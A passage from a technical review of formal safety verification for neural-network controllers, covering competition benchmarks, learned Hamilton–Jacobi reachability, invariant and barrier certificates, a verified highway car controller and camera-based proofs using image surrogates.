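| CORA | 412 s, with repeated cutting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the robust network, although the plant, the initial set and the number of neurons were the same. So differences between networks of the same size can affect CORA's running time more than a moderate change in size. The benchmark only checks that the robot avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal, so it doesn't measure whether robust training makes the robot slower or less efficient.

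A robust controller can still violate its specification. The competition's double-pendulum benchmark has a "less robust" and a "more robust" network. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust network meets its specification, in 67 and 825 seconds respectively. The more robust network violated its own, stricter specification. Three tools found a counterexample within six seconds, which is useful to a developer who can still retrain the network.

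### Splitting a large system into small proofs

Some large systems consist of many similar parts, each interacting with only a few others. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure for vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids. It proves string stability, which means a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Without string stability, light braking at the front of a platoon can force vehicles further back to stop.

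The method gives each vehicle *i* a function *V*ᵢ, itself a small neural network, that measures how far the vehicle is from its desired state. The verifier then checks a condition for each vehicle that involves only the vehicle itself and its neighbours:

next *V*ᵢ ≤ weighted sum of the current *V* of vehicle *i* and its neighbours + ψ × disturbance

The weights must be positive and add up to at most 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If no vehicle's *V* currently exceeds *M*, then no vehicle's next *V* can exceed (1 − ε) × *M* + ψ × disturbance, where ψ is a fixed factor. Repeating this step shows that the largest *V* in the platoon eventually settles at or below ψ × disturbance / ε. The number of vehicles does not appear in this limit. One large proof can therefore be replaced by many small ones, and vehicles with the same structure can share a proof.

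Zhou and colleagues tested the approach in numerical simulations. It does not scale exponentially with the number of vehicles, but it does with the number of variables that describe one vehicle and its neighbours. String stability also does not guarantee collision avoidance, because a platoon could damp every disturbance and still start with gaps too short for an emergency stop. In city traffic, the neighbours are unknown vehicles whose controllers nobody has verified.

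### Learned Hamilton–Jacobi methods

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe states and works backward in time to find every state from which the machine can no longer avoid them. It uses a function *l*, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. The value of a state is the lowest *l* that the machine will encounter within the horizon under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. A positive value means the machine can stay safe.

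For a car approaching a wall at speed *v*, with a gap *d* and maximum braking *a*, the value over a long enough horizon is *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). At 10 m/s with maximum braking of 6 m/s², a gap of 10 metres has a value of about 1.7 metres, so the car can stop in time. A gap of 8 metres has a value of about −0.3 metres, so no controller can prevent the crash. Most systems have no such formula, so a solver computes the values on a grid.

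This works very well in low dimensions. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applied it to fixed controllers, including neural networks, instead of the best possible controller. In one test, a network steered a rover with three state variables past an obstacle, and the grid had 100 points per axis. The set of states that the method could not declare safe was about a third to half the size of the set left by NNV, a verifier that propagates sets. The method took about 27 seconds on a GPU, compared with 15 minutes for NNV on 24 processor cores. Three state variables are enough for a slow wheeled robot, but a quadrotor would need the 10²⁴-point grid.

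DeepReach (2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that learns the value function. Training checks the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states, so the computation required no longer depends directly on a grid. But the learned values contain errors, and one that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe.

In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) change the training so that errors fall mostly on the cautious side. They prove that an exact solution of their modified equation would never classify an unsafe state as safe, but the trained network only approximates that solution. In a six-variable model of two aircraft, the network classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. They also used the learned function to override a simple controller whenever its value dropped to zero or below. Against an adversarial second aircraft, 7.8%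 of simulated flights still ended in a collision, even though all began in a state known to be safe. Without the override, 16% ended in a collision.

The largest model in that work is a quadrotor with 13 state variables, one more than in the competition because it describes orientation with four numbers instead of three. No exact solution exists to compare against at this size, so Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points. From these they derived an error bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the sampled region. They do not regard this as a formal certificate. The remaining 1% could lie anywhere, including along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where errors matter most.

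*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) goes up to 40 state variables and shows that an average error rate can be misleading in high dimensions. The 40-variable system is a mathematical test case with a known solution, not a robot. The usual measure is the percentage of states classified as safe that are actually unsafe. An existing method, MPC-DeepReach, scored best at 0.25%, compared with 3.04% for Contract2Reach. But MPC-DeepReach's boundary between safe and unsafe states had the wrong number of curves on 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space, compared with 27 for Contract2Reach. The slices occupy so little of the 40-dimensional space that errors on them hardly affect the average. The error rates were calculated from a million random states, which is only as many as a grid with about 1.4 points per axis would contain.

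Other work tries to recover stronger guarantees. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) computes a cautious safe set with a probabilistic guarantee, then refines it during operation around the states that matter. The paper tests this method in simulated drone races. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and Wei, 2024) includes a verifier in training and obtains formally verified value functions for nine common control tasks. This formal guarantee is stronger than a sampled one, but the verifier again has to cover every state.

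*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports the highest dimension. It describes a safety filter for small racing cars that takes more than 16,000 sensor inputs, which are not state variables. The filter also ran on a physical car. The result shows that a learned filter can work with rich sensor data, but it is not a proof covering every situation that could produce such data.

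### From benchmarks to a street

Formal proofs can handle, or nearly handle, the number of state variables in the robots themselves. A pavement robot and one pedestrian have eight state variables together, four each. This is between the cruise control and quadrotor benchmarks, so a proof that the robot brakes for a single pedestrian is realistic if the proof can assume the pedestrian's position is known.

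A robotaxi at a junction with 20 other road users needs 84 state variables, four for each road user including itself, which is seven times as many as the quadrotor. Splitting each variable's range in two would produce 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵, boxes. A verifier could leave out road users who are too far away to matter within the next few seconds, but the proof would then need a justified limit on how fast they can approach. The number of variables also changes whenever someone steps out from behind a parked van, whereas every benchmark in the competition has a fixed number.

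Network size adds a separate difficulty. NVIDIA's Alpamayo has about a million times as many parameters as the quadrotor's network, and a closed-loop proof has to bound the network again at every control step. If a verifier linked all the steps into one graph, as CLIPPER does, a five-second proof at ten commands per second would contain 50 copies of the network, or about 500 billion parameters. Treating each step separately would need only one copy at a time, but the bounds would be looser because the links between steps would be lost.

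## Time horizon

A robot that issues ten commands per second takes 12,000 control steps on a 20-minute trip. The quadrotor proof covers 50 steps. The longest benchmark in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition is CartPole, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart for 500 steps of 0.02 seconds each, or ten seconds in total.

| System | Time between commands | Horizon | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
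| TORA, first network | 1 s | 20 s | 20 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 s | 40 |
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 |
| CartPole | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 |
| A 20-minute trip | 0.1 s | 1,200 s | 12,000 |

Running the same tools for longer does not close the gap. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the performance of such tools degrades rapidly as the horizon grows.

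### How errors compound

Each step of a set-based proof starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. The verifier therefore propagates states that the machine can never reach, and adds a new margin of error around them.

Suppose the box bounding a drone's position starts 0.01 metres wide and grows by 5% per step. After 50 steps it is 11 centimetres wide, which may be good enough. It is 1.3 metres wide after 100 steps, 173 metres after 200, and about 390,000 kilometres after 500. Starting with a smaller box hardly helps. The width doubles about every 14 steps, so halving the initial width extends the proof by only 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten commands per second.

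The computed bounds can grow by 5% per step without the machine being unstable. In an undamped oscillation, for example, the set of possible states can rotate without changing size. If the verifier rotates its current box by 3 degrees at each step and encloses the result in a new box with sides parallel to the axes, the box becomes about 5% wider every step. A box 1.41 times as wide as the first would always contain the true set.

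Stable dynamics work in the other direction, since they bring neighbouring states closer together. A simplified formula for the width of the box combines the two effects:

next width = *c* × *g* × width + *e*

Here *c* is the factor by which the closed loop spreads or contracts the states, *g* is the factor by which the over-approximation enlarges them, and *e* is a fixed error added at each step. If *c* × *g* is below 1, the width of the box settles at *e* / (1 − *c* × *g*). With *c* = 0.9, *g* = 1.05 and *e* = 0.0001 metres, the width shrinks from 0.01 metres to less than 0.002 and stays there. With *c* = 0.97, *c* × *g* is about 1.02, so the computed reachable set grows without limit even though the closed loop is still stable and can appear so in simulation.

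*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) measures this growth on a quadrotor task. At five times the original horizon, the ratio measuring how loose the sets were reached 18.6 for a continuous-time model. Splitting the sets reduced it to 6.2. Both figures understate the problem because they exclude the runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Sets for a discrete-time model stayed relatively stable.

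A verifier can avoid some of the error accumulation by bounding several steps together, as CLIPPER does. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes one-shot reachability, in which the verifier computes the set at the final step directly from the initial set, but the problem grows with every step included. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) divides the horizon into segments and trains a small model for each segment to predict it directly from the starting state. Errors then don't pass from one segment to the next, but the guarantee is statistical. Predicting far ahead directly is also harder to learn. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for learned prediction models and concludes that direct prediction moves the difficulty of long horizons elsewhere without eliminating it.

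The problem is worse for controllers that run an optimisation at every step, because the verifier also has to follow the optimiser's iterations. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), the effective horizon is roughly the number of control steps multiplied by the number of iterations per step. Fifty control steps with 20 iterations each would give an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps.

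### Why CartPole and docking remain hard

The CartPole network has eight seconds to bring the pole upright and the cart to the middle of its rail. For the next two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its rate of rotation must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA was the only tool to report a proof, after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its width. With four state variables, that leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states.

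Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of control steps makes the approximations too loose for most tools. The benchmark's equations support this. Once an uncontrolled pole starts to fall, its tilt grows by about 11% in each 0.02-second step. The network's commands counteract the fall, but the computed set reflects this only if the verifier tracks which command goes with which tilt. To meet the specification, the computed set must also shrink from CORA's starting range of ±0.04 to ±0.001 in 400 steps, an average of 0.9% per step, including all approximation errors.

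Docking has only 40 steps. The difficulty is its speed limit, which rises with the distance to the other spacecraft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a curved surface involving all four state variables. The tools can't check it by comparing one variable with a fixed number.

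The margin is also very small at the start. The speed limit at the closest starting position, 99 metres away, is 0.403 m/s, and the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. Overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the result inconclusive. JuliaReach's proof halved the starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s and made the margin about 28 times as wide. That proof therefore leaves out the starting states closest to a violation, where a proof would be most informative.

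### Proofs without a time limit

A proof can cover an unlimited horizon if it considers a single step from a well-chosen set of states. An invariant set *S* has this property:

*For every state in S and every disturbance in E, the next state is also in S.*

If the machine starts in *S*, it is still in *S* after one step, and so after every later step. If *S* contains no unsafe states, the machine is safe forever. Errors cannot compound, because the verifier computes only one step. However, someone has to find *S* first, and the verifier then has to check all of it, which is usually much larger than the initial set of a five-second proof.

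Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a controller together with an invariant polytope, a set with flat faces. They prove invariance by checking the signs of certain quantities at a single point of a larger auxiliary system. This avoids covering the whole set with small boxes, and the method scales to more than 50 state variables. But the polytopes are convex, so they cannot surround an obstacle and are better suited to holding a machine near a target than to driving around other road users. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) instead describes a method for finding the largest possible invariant set by dividing the state space into grid cells, whose number grows exponentially with the state dimension.

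A barrier certificate describes an invariant set through a function *h* that is negative in every unsafe state. In one common form, whenever *h* is zero or positive, it has to satisfy

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(state), with γ between 0 and 1

If *h* starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. With γ = 0.1, for instance, *h* can lose at most a tenth of its value at each step, so the machine has to approach an obstacle more and more slowly.

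*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) trains a network to serve as *h*. The network's inputs describe the machine relative to an obstacle, so it works on new maps without retraining. The formal checks cover two planar systems, the larger of which is an aircraft with about six state variables. The paper also simulates a quadrotor in 30-second flights among up to four spherical obstacles.

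Learned certificate functions without such checks have been applied to systems with many more dimensions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists applications to a four-legged robot with 36 dimensions and to simulated city driving with 200. It also lists scalability and formal guarantees among the field's open challenges.

A Lyapunov function *V* proves something stronger, namely that the machine approaches a target state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps:

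*V*(target) = 0, and for every other state *V*(state) > 0 and *V*(next state) < *V*(state)

*V* behaves like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. For any level *c*, the states with *V* ≤ *c* form an invariant set if the conditions hold throughout it. If none of those states is unsafe, the same proof establishes safety.

The decrease in *V* is hardest to check close to the target, where it is so small that a tiny approximation error can hide it. For a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) therefore uses a solver to prove the conditions over the wider region and a standard analysis of the linearised equations to cover the states next to the target.

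The largest single machine among the recent Lyapunov examples is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. It is part of a benchmark in the network verification competition reported by Ladner and colleagues. The proposers replaced its equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that the whole problem consists of ReLU functions. A proof therefore applies to the aircraft only as far as this network reproduces its motion. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) certifies a path-tracking controller and leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training such functions. Zhou and colleagues' vehicle platoons are larger overall, but their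 method splits the proof into conditions that each involve only a few neighbouring vehicles.

With all three approaches, a longer trip no longer makes the calculation harder, but the number of state variables matters even more than before.

### Separating the network from the physics

Engineers can also find the invariant by hand and then work out what the network has to do to preserve it. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model of a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor that measures the car's position on the road is off by at most 0.25. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies one condition whenever both of its inputs lie between −3.25 and 3.25:

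| output + 2 × current reading − previous reading | < 1.25

A network verifier shows that the trained network satisfies the condition, and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, confirms that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road. Neither step depends on the number of time steps, so the guarantee has no time limit. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in four different proof assistants. They also proved a guarantee with no time limit for a continuous-time model of a medical device with a neural controller.

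### Neural highway driving in KeYmaera X

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same division to highway driving. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The model has two cars of length *L* on one straight lane that must not collide. The controlled car reacts at irregular intervals of at most *T* seconds and can always brake at a rate of at least *b*. The other car can accelerate or brake at any time, up to a maximum braking rate *B*.

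When the controlled car is behind, the central condition compares where the two cars would stop:

own position + own speed² / (2*b*) + *L* < other position + other speed² / (2*B*)

If this holds at the start, and the controller follows the rules below, the cars never collide, however long the trip. The proof leaves *L*, *T*, *b*, *B* and the speed limit as symbols, so it covers every permitted choice of values. A similar theorem covers the case where the controlled car is in front.

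Braking is always allowed. The controller may choose another action only if the car could still stop in time after continuing that action for *T* seconds and then braking. For an invented example, let both cars travel at 30 m/s, with *L* = 5 m, *T* = 1 s, *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The controlled car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the other car 56.25 metres. The distance between their positions must exceed these values:

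| Action for the next second | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Brake | 61.25 m |
| Hold speed | 91.25 m |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 125.25 m |

To connect the theorem to a concrete network, Prebet and colleagues first adapted the model to the network's output, which is a score for each of three actions: brake, hold speed or accelerate. The car takes the action with the highest score. From the adapted model they derived a formula that specifies which actions are safe in which states. The network inherits the unlimited guarantee if the following statement is true:

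*For every state in the invariant set, the network chooses an action that the formula allows.*

This statement concerns the network alone, but it contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers can't handle. Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a tool that can handle them and also lists all the regions of the input space where the network chooses wrongly.

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. According to slides by Prebet and colleagues, it had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. NCubeV then ran for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions with unsafe choices. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every one of them. When the car in front made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

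The simulator's traffic helps explain why the network had not learned to brake. The other cars followed a model designed for studying congestion, in which they rarely brake hard. In a separate test, the car in front always made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its guaranteed minimum braking. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. A runtime monitor based on the same formula reduced the crashes to zero.

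Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where other cars often braked hard. It also had no crashes in 1,000 runs, this time with emergency braking, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. The unlimited guarantee holds for the abstract controller, but neither trained network qualified for it.

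The project also uncovered several mismatches between the model and the simulator. The case study's specification says that the "brake" action slows the car down, but by default the simulator lowers the car's target speed by one notch instead. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s when the controller chose to brake. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and retrained the network before they began verification.

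Another mismatch seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic, and 40 of those with emergency braking, the car would have crashed even if it had braked. The simulator calculates motion in time steps that were too coarse, and the collisions under braking disappeared when the steps were shorter. In nearly all of these cases, the network's own choice still caused a crash.

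Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They add that when the model and the simulator disagree, the model will not always be right. The study did not include a physical car, which would introduce further differences. The model also assumes exact knowledge of both cars' positions and speeds, and it leaves out lane changes.

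### Does replanning make short proofs sufficient?

A robot makes a new decision many times per second, so a proof arguably never needs to cover more than the next few seconds. By the time it expires, the robot will have made a new plan with a new proof.

A car approaching a wall shows the flaw in this argument. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s², and must be proved not to hit anything within the next two seconds. At 70 metres from the wall, the proof succeeds because the car would travel only 60 metres in two seconds at constant speed. But the car needs 75 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid the crash.

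A longer horizon makes this less likely, but five seconds can also be too short. A follower that never brakes and later hits the lead car would still satisfy the cruise control specification. The cruise control proof also can't be repeated from where it ends, because it assumes that the lead car starts out driving steadily, and after five seconds that car has slowed to about 23 m/s and is still braking. Safety from that point requires a different proof, and the first one doesn't guarantee that such a proof exists.

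Replanning works if every short proof ends in a state from which safety can be proved again. The highway model has this property because each action is allowed only if braking at the next decision would still prevent a collision. The controller therefore always has a safe option left, and a horizon of one reaction time plus the braking distance is enough for a trip of any length. A standstill can be the safe final state for a pavement robot away from a road crossing, but not for a car in a freeway lane or a multirotor in the air.

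The new proof must also be ready before the old one expires. CORA took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of quadrotor flight, which is far too slow to repeat in the air. With an invariant set, the slow proof is finished before departure, and the robot only has to check that its state is still inside the set. That check depends on an accurate estimate of the state from the robot's sensors.

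## Proofs that include the camera

In most of the proofs described so far, the controller receives the machine's exact state. If it relies on a camera instead, a proof about the closed loop also has to cover the step from the machine's state to the camera's image.

### Why a camera has no usable equation

A short equation can describe how a car slows down, because the result depends on a few known quantities. A camera image also depends on everything else in view, such as the angle of the sun, rain on the road and the colour of the car ahead. In symbols,

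image = *h*(state, conditions)

but nobody can write down *h* or list all the conditions. The specification has the same problem. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a network that should recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. A verifier can't check this, because there is no mathematical definition of the set of all such images.

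Robustness proofs avoid the problem by starting from one image and letting each pixel change slightly, which covers sensor noise. But Estornell, Jung and Everett point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in the image. A pixel tolerance wide enough to include the turn would also allow a huge number of images that no camera could take.

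### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A perception surrogate is a small generative model that replaces the camera during verification and produces an image for each state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach with an aircraft that steers itself along a runway.

Their surrogate comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers, the latent variables. The other network learns to tell these images from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. After training, the state determines where the runway appears in the image, and the latent variables account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

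Connecting the generator *g* to the controller *u* closes the loop:

next state = *f*(state, *u*(*g*(state, *z*)))

Here *f* is the plant model and *z* stands for the latent variables. The image is an intermediate result inside a combined network. The controller alone has 128 inputs, one per pixel, but the combined network has only four (two state variables and two latent variables). The verifier lets *z* take any value within a fixed range at every step, much as it treats gusts of wind. It can then use the methods developed for controllers without cameras.

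The two state variables are the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. A Cessna taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing, and a network estimates both variables from each image. A simple formula then sets the steering angle:

steering angle = −0.74 × estimated distance − 0.44 × estimated heading error

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images in a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway, and shrank them to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. They divided the range of states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. From these bounds, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely, because the region is an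 invariant set.

Cai and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a tighter method that tracked which steering command goes with which state and bounded two control steps at once. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240, but the computation took 3,955 hours for a system with only two state variables. Bounding one step at a time took 51 hours and gave 383 cells.

### The emergency braking benchmark

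Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state again has two variables, a distance of up to 60 metres and a speed of up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image. Another uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The proof assumes that this speed is exact.

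A grid divides the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images the surrogate produces. It counts as falsified if a simulation starting in it ends in a collision.

Bounding one step at a time verified no cells, not even the one where the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and almost stationary. The grid causes this by overstating how far the car can move. At 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 centimetres in a control step, which takes it just across the border of the next cell, and the verifier then treats that whole cell as reachable. In the verifier's calculation, the car can therefore advance 0.6 metres per step, as if it were driving at 12 m/s, and it hits the obstacle after about five seconds.

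Cai and colleagues reduced this error by linking several control steps into one large network and rounding to the grid only at the end. They verified 384 cells with two linked steps and 2,669 with three. Simulations falsified 3,463 of the remaining cells, which left 3,868, or 38.7% of the total, undecided. Linking more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

They also tried issuing commands less often, so that the car moved further between roundings. This made the controllers much easier to verify, with the undecided share falling to 7.4% at 10 commands per second and 3.5% at 5. The slower controllers braked slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more falsified cells respectively.

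### Deciding every cell

In September 2026 the group that developed CLIPPER settled all of the remaining greyscale cells, at the original 20 commands per second and with the same GAN. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe a procedure that tries cheap methods first:

1. It simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent variables in each cell, looking for collisions.
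2. For cells without a collision, it computes the reachable set forward in time and splits the cell into smaller pieces where the result is too loose.
3. If pieces remain undecided, it bounds several control steps together.
4. Finally, it works backward from the collision states to find every state that could lead to one, and checks that the forward reachable set contains none of them.

Working backward accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells, and bounding several steps together accounted for only three. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why the second method helped so little.

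| Images | Method | Surrogate | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Three linked steps (2024) | GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Combined procedure (2026) | GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Combined procedure (2026) | World model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The figure of 374 GPU-hours is only a rough comparison, because Cai and colleagues report it for the version with 10 commands per second. The difference between easy and hard cells is clearer. The new procedure took less than 10 GPU-hours on the 2,669 cells that the older method could verify, or about 13 seconds each, and about 1,030 GPU-hours on the 3,868 cells that the older method left undecided, or 16 minutes each.

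In most of the falsified cells, the car is too close and too fast to stop whatever the controller does, so these cells do not point to a fault in the controller. Such states make up nearly a third of the state space. The plant model's hardest braking is 7.93 m/s², at which a car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a stochastic world model, an image generator whose latent variables stand for physical quantities. Their model has one such variable, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The state fixes the layout of the scene, and the sun's altitude then rescales and shifts the brightness of each colour. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, because a range of sun altitudes describes physical lighting conditions, while the GAN's range of latent values, −0.01 to 0.01, does not correspond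 to any particular light or weather.

The world model is also small, with 28,591 parameters compared with 3.86 million for the colour GAN. The verification problem with that GAN did not fit into the memory of an H100, a data-centre GPU. With the world model, the procedure decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on a single GPU.

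Cai and colleagues had already analysed the colour-image version at 10 commands per second, using the original GAN. Their analysis took 3,609 GPU-hours and left 7.8% of the cells undecided. The 2026 result doubles the command rate but applies to a different perception network.

### Accuracy against ease of proof

The original colour benchmark estimates distance with an attention-based network, in which each part of the image can affect how the network weighs every other part. Verifiers still cannot bound attention efficiently, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. To measure the effect of this choice, they gave three networks 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of 100 cells.

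| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Average error (m) | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.383 | 55 |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 0.166 | 10 |

The two small networks are equally accurate, so attention by itself roughly halves the number of cells verified. The large attention network has less than half the error of the others, but the procedure verified only a twelfth as many cells for it as for the convolutional network. A developer who wants a proof with a reasonable amount of computation would have to accept a less accurate estimate of the distance to the car ahead. Commercial developers are unlikely to do this, since a better estimate prevents accidents even without a proof.

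### The missing link to the real camera

These guarantees all apply to the surrogate. They would hold for a real car if, in every state, every image from the real camera led to a command within the range the verifier computed from the surrogate's images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the surrogate on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, so it approximates a simulated camera, which in turn approximates a physical one.

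On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the colour world model scored 0.823 on simulated drives that it had not seen in training, and the GAN scored 0.489. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received the sun's altitude for each test image and was trained on drives from the same collection. A high average score is also weak evidence of how the controller will respond, because its response may depend on a few pixels.

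Katz and colleagues used a stricter check. For each training image, a solver searches for the closest image the generator can produce. This exposed a defect in one version of their generator, which left out large parts of the centre line's dashes. But the check uses only images the developers already have, so if none of them shows a wet runway, neither the generator nor the check covers one. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

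Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how likely a model of perception errors built in one environment is to hold in another. They record how often perception makes errors of different sizes in the first environment and build a model that gives each frequency a range. A verifier computes the lowest probability of safe operation consistent with the model. The team then collects data in the new environment and calculates the probability that the frequencies there also fall within the ranges. The result combines the two probabilities in a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs" (the numbers are invented). They tested the method on a synthetic task and on mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.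 The method needs data from each new environment, which for a delivery robot could mean every new district and season.

### One image per state

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a GAN's latent variables are harmful for verification. The variables have no physical meaning, so developers choose wide ranges for them, and the verifier has to cover images that the camera would never take. Their alternative is a deterministic world model, which has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state.

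Training this model puts the most weight on the pixels that affect the controller. It also penalises differences between the controller's commands on generated and real images, which are more relevant to a proof than visual similarity. In the mountain car task, this penalty cut the average difference between the real and surrogate trajectories from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of states. Across four simulated tasks with 96 by 96 pixel images, the verifier's bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times as wide with a GAN as with the deterministic model.

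The method must assume that the camera always produces the same image for a given state. A passing cloud violates this assumption, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that large lighting changes or a cluttered background may cause difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model leaves out the variation that makes cameras hard to verify. Their sun-altitude variable is a reasonable compromise because it keeps some variation but limits it to a range that an engineer can measure.

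Even without latent variables, images make the bounds looser. On average, the image generator and controller together caused 67% to 78% of the excess width of the computed sets, depending on the task, and the plant equations caused the rest. In CLIPPER's benchmarks without cameras, the plant equations were the main source of error. Geng and colleagues also tried a braking problem with four state variables and uncertain brakes. The car started 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle, and the proof covered two seconds. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 55.6% of the initial set was still undecided.

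### Calculating the image from geometry

Estornell and colleagues calculate the possible images instead of learning them. They divide a scene into objects and specify how each one moves as the system's state changes. One of their examples, Acrobot, is a simulated pendulum with two linked arms. If the first arm's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees, the method bounds the value of each pixel over all rotations in that range. It does the same for the second arm, which also shifts when the first one turns, and then layers the results into bounds for the whole image.

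These bounds contain every image the specified scene can produce and do not rely on a learned generator. Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets over several time steps for colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The bounds tended to loosen at higher resolution. The approach requires a scene of separate objects whose appearance and motion are fully specified, so it suits a simulated pendulum much better than a street. Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would require further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

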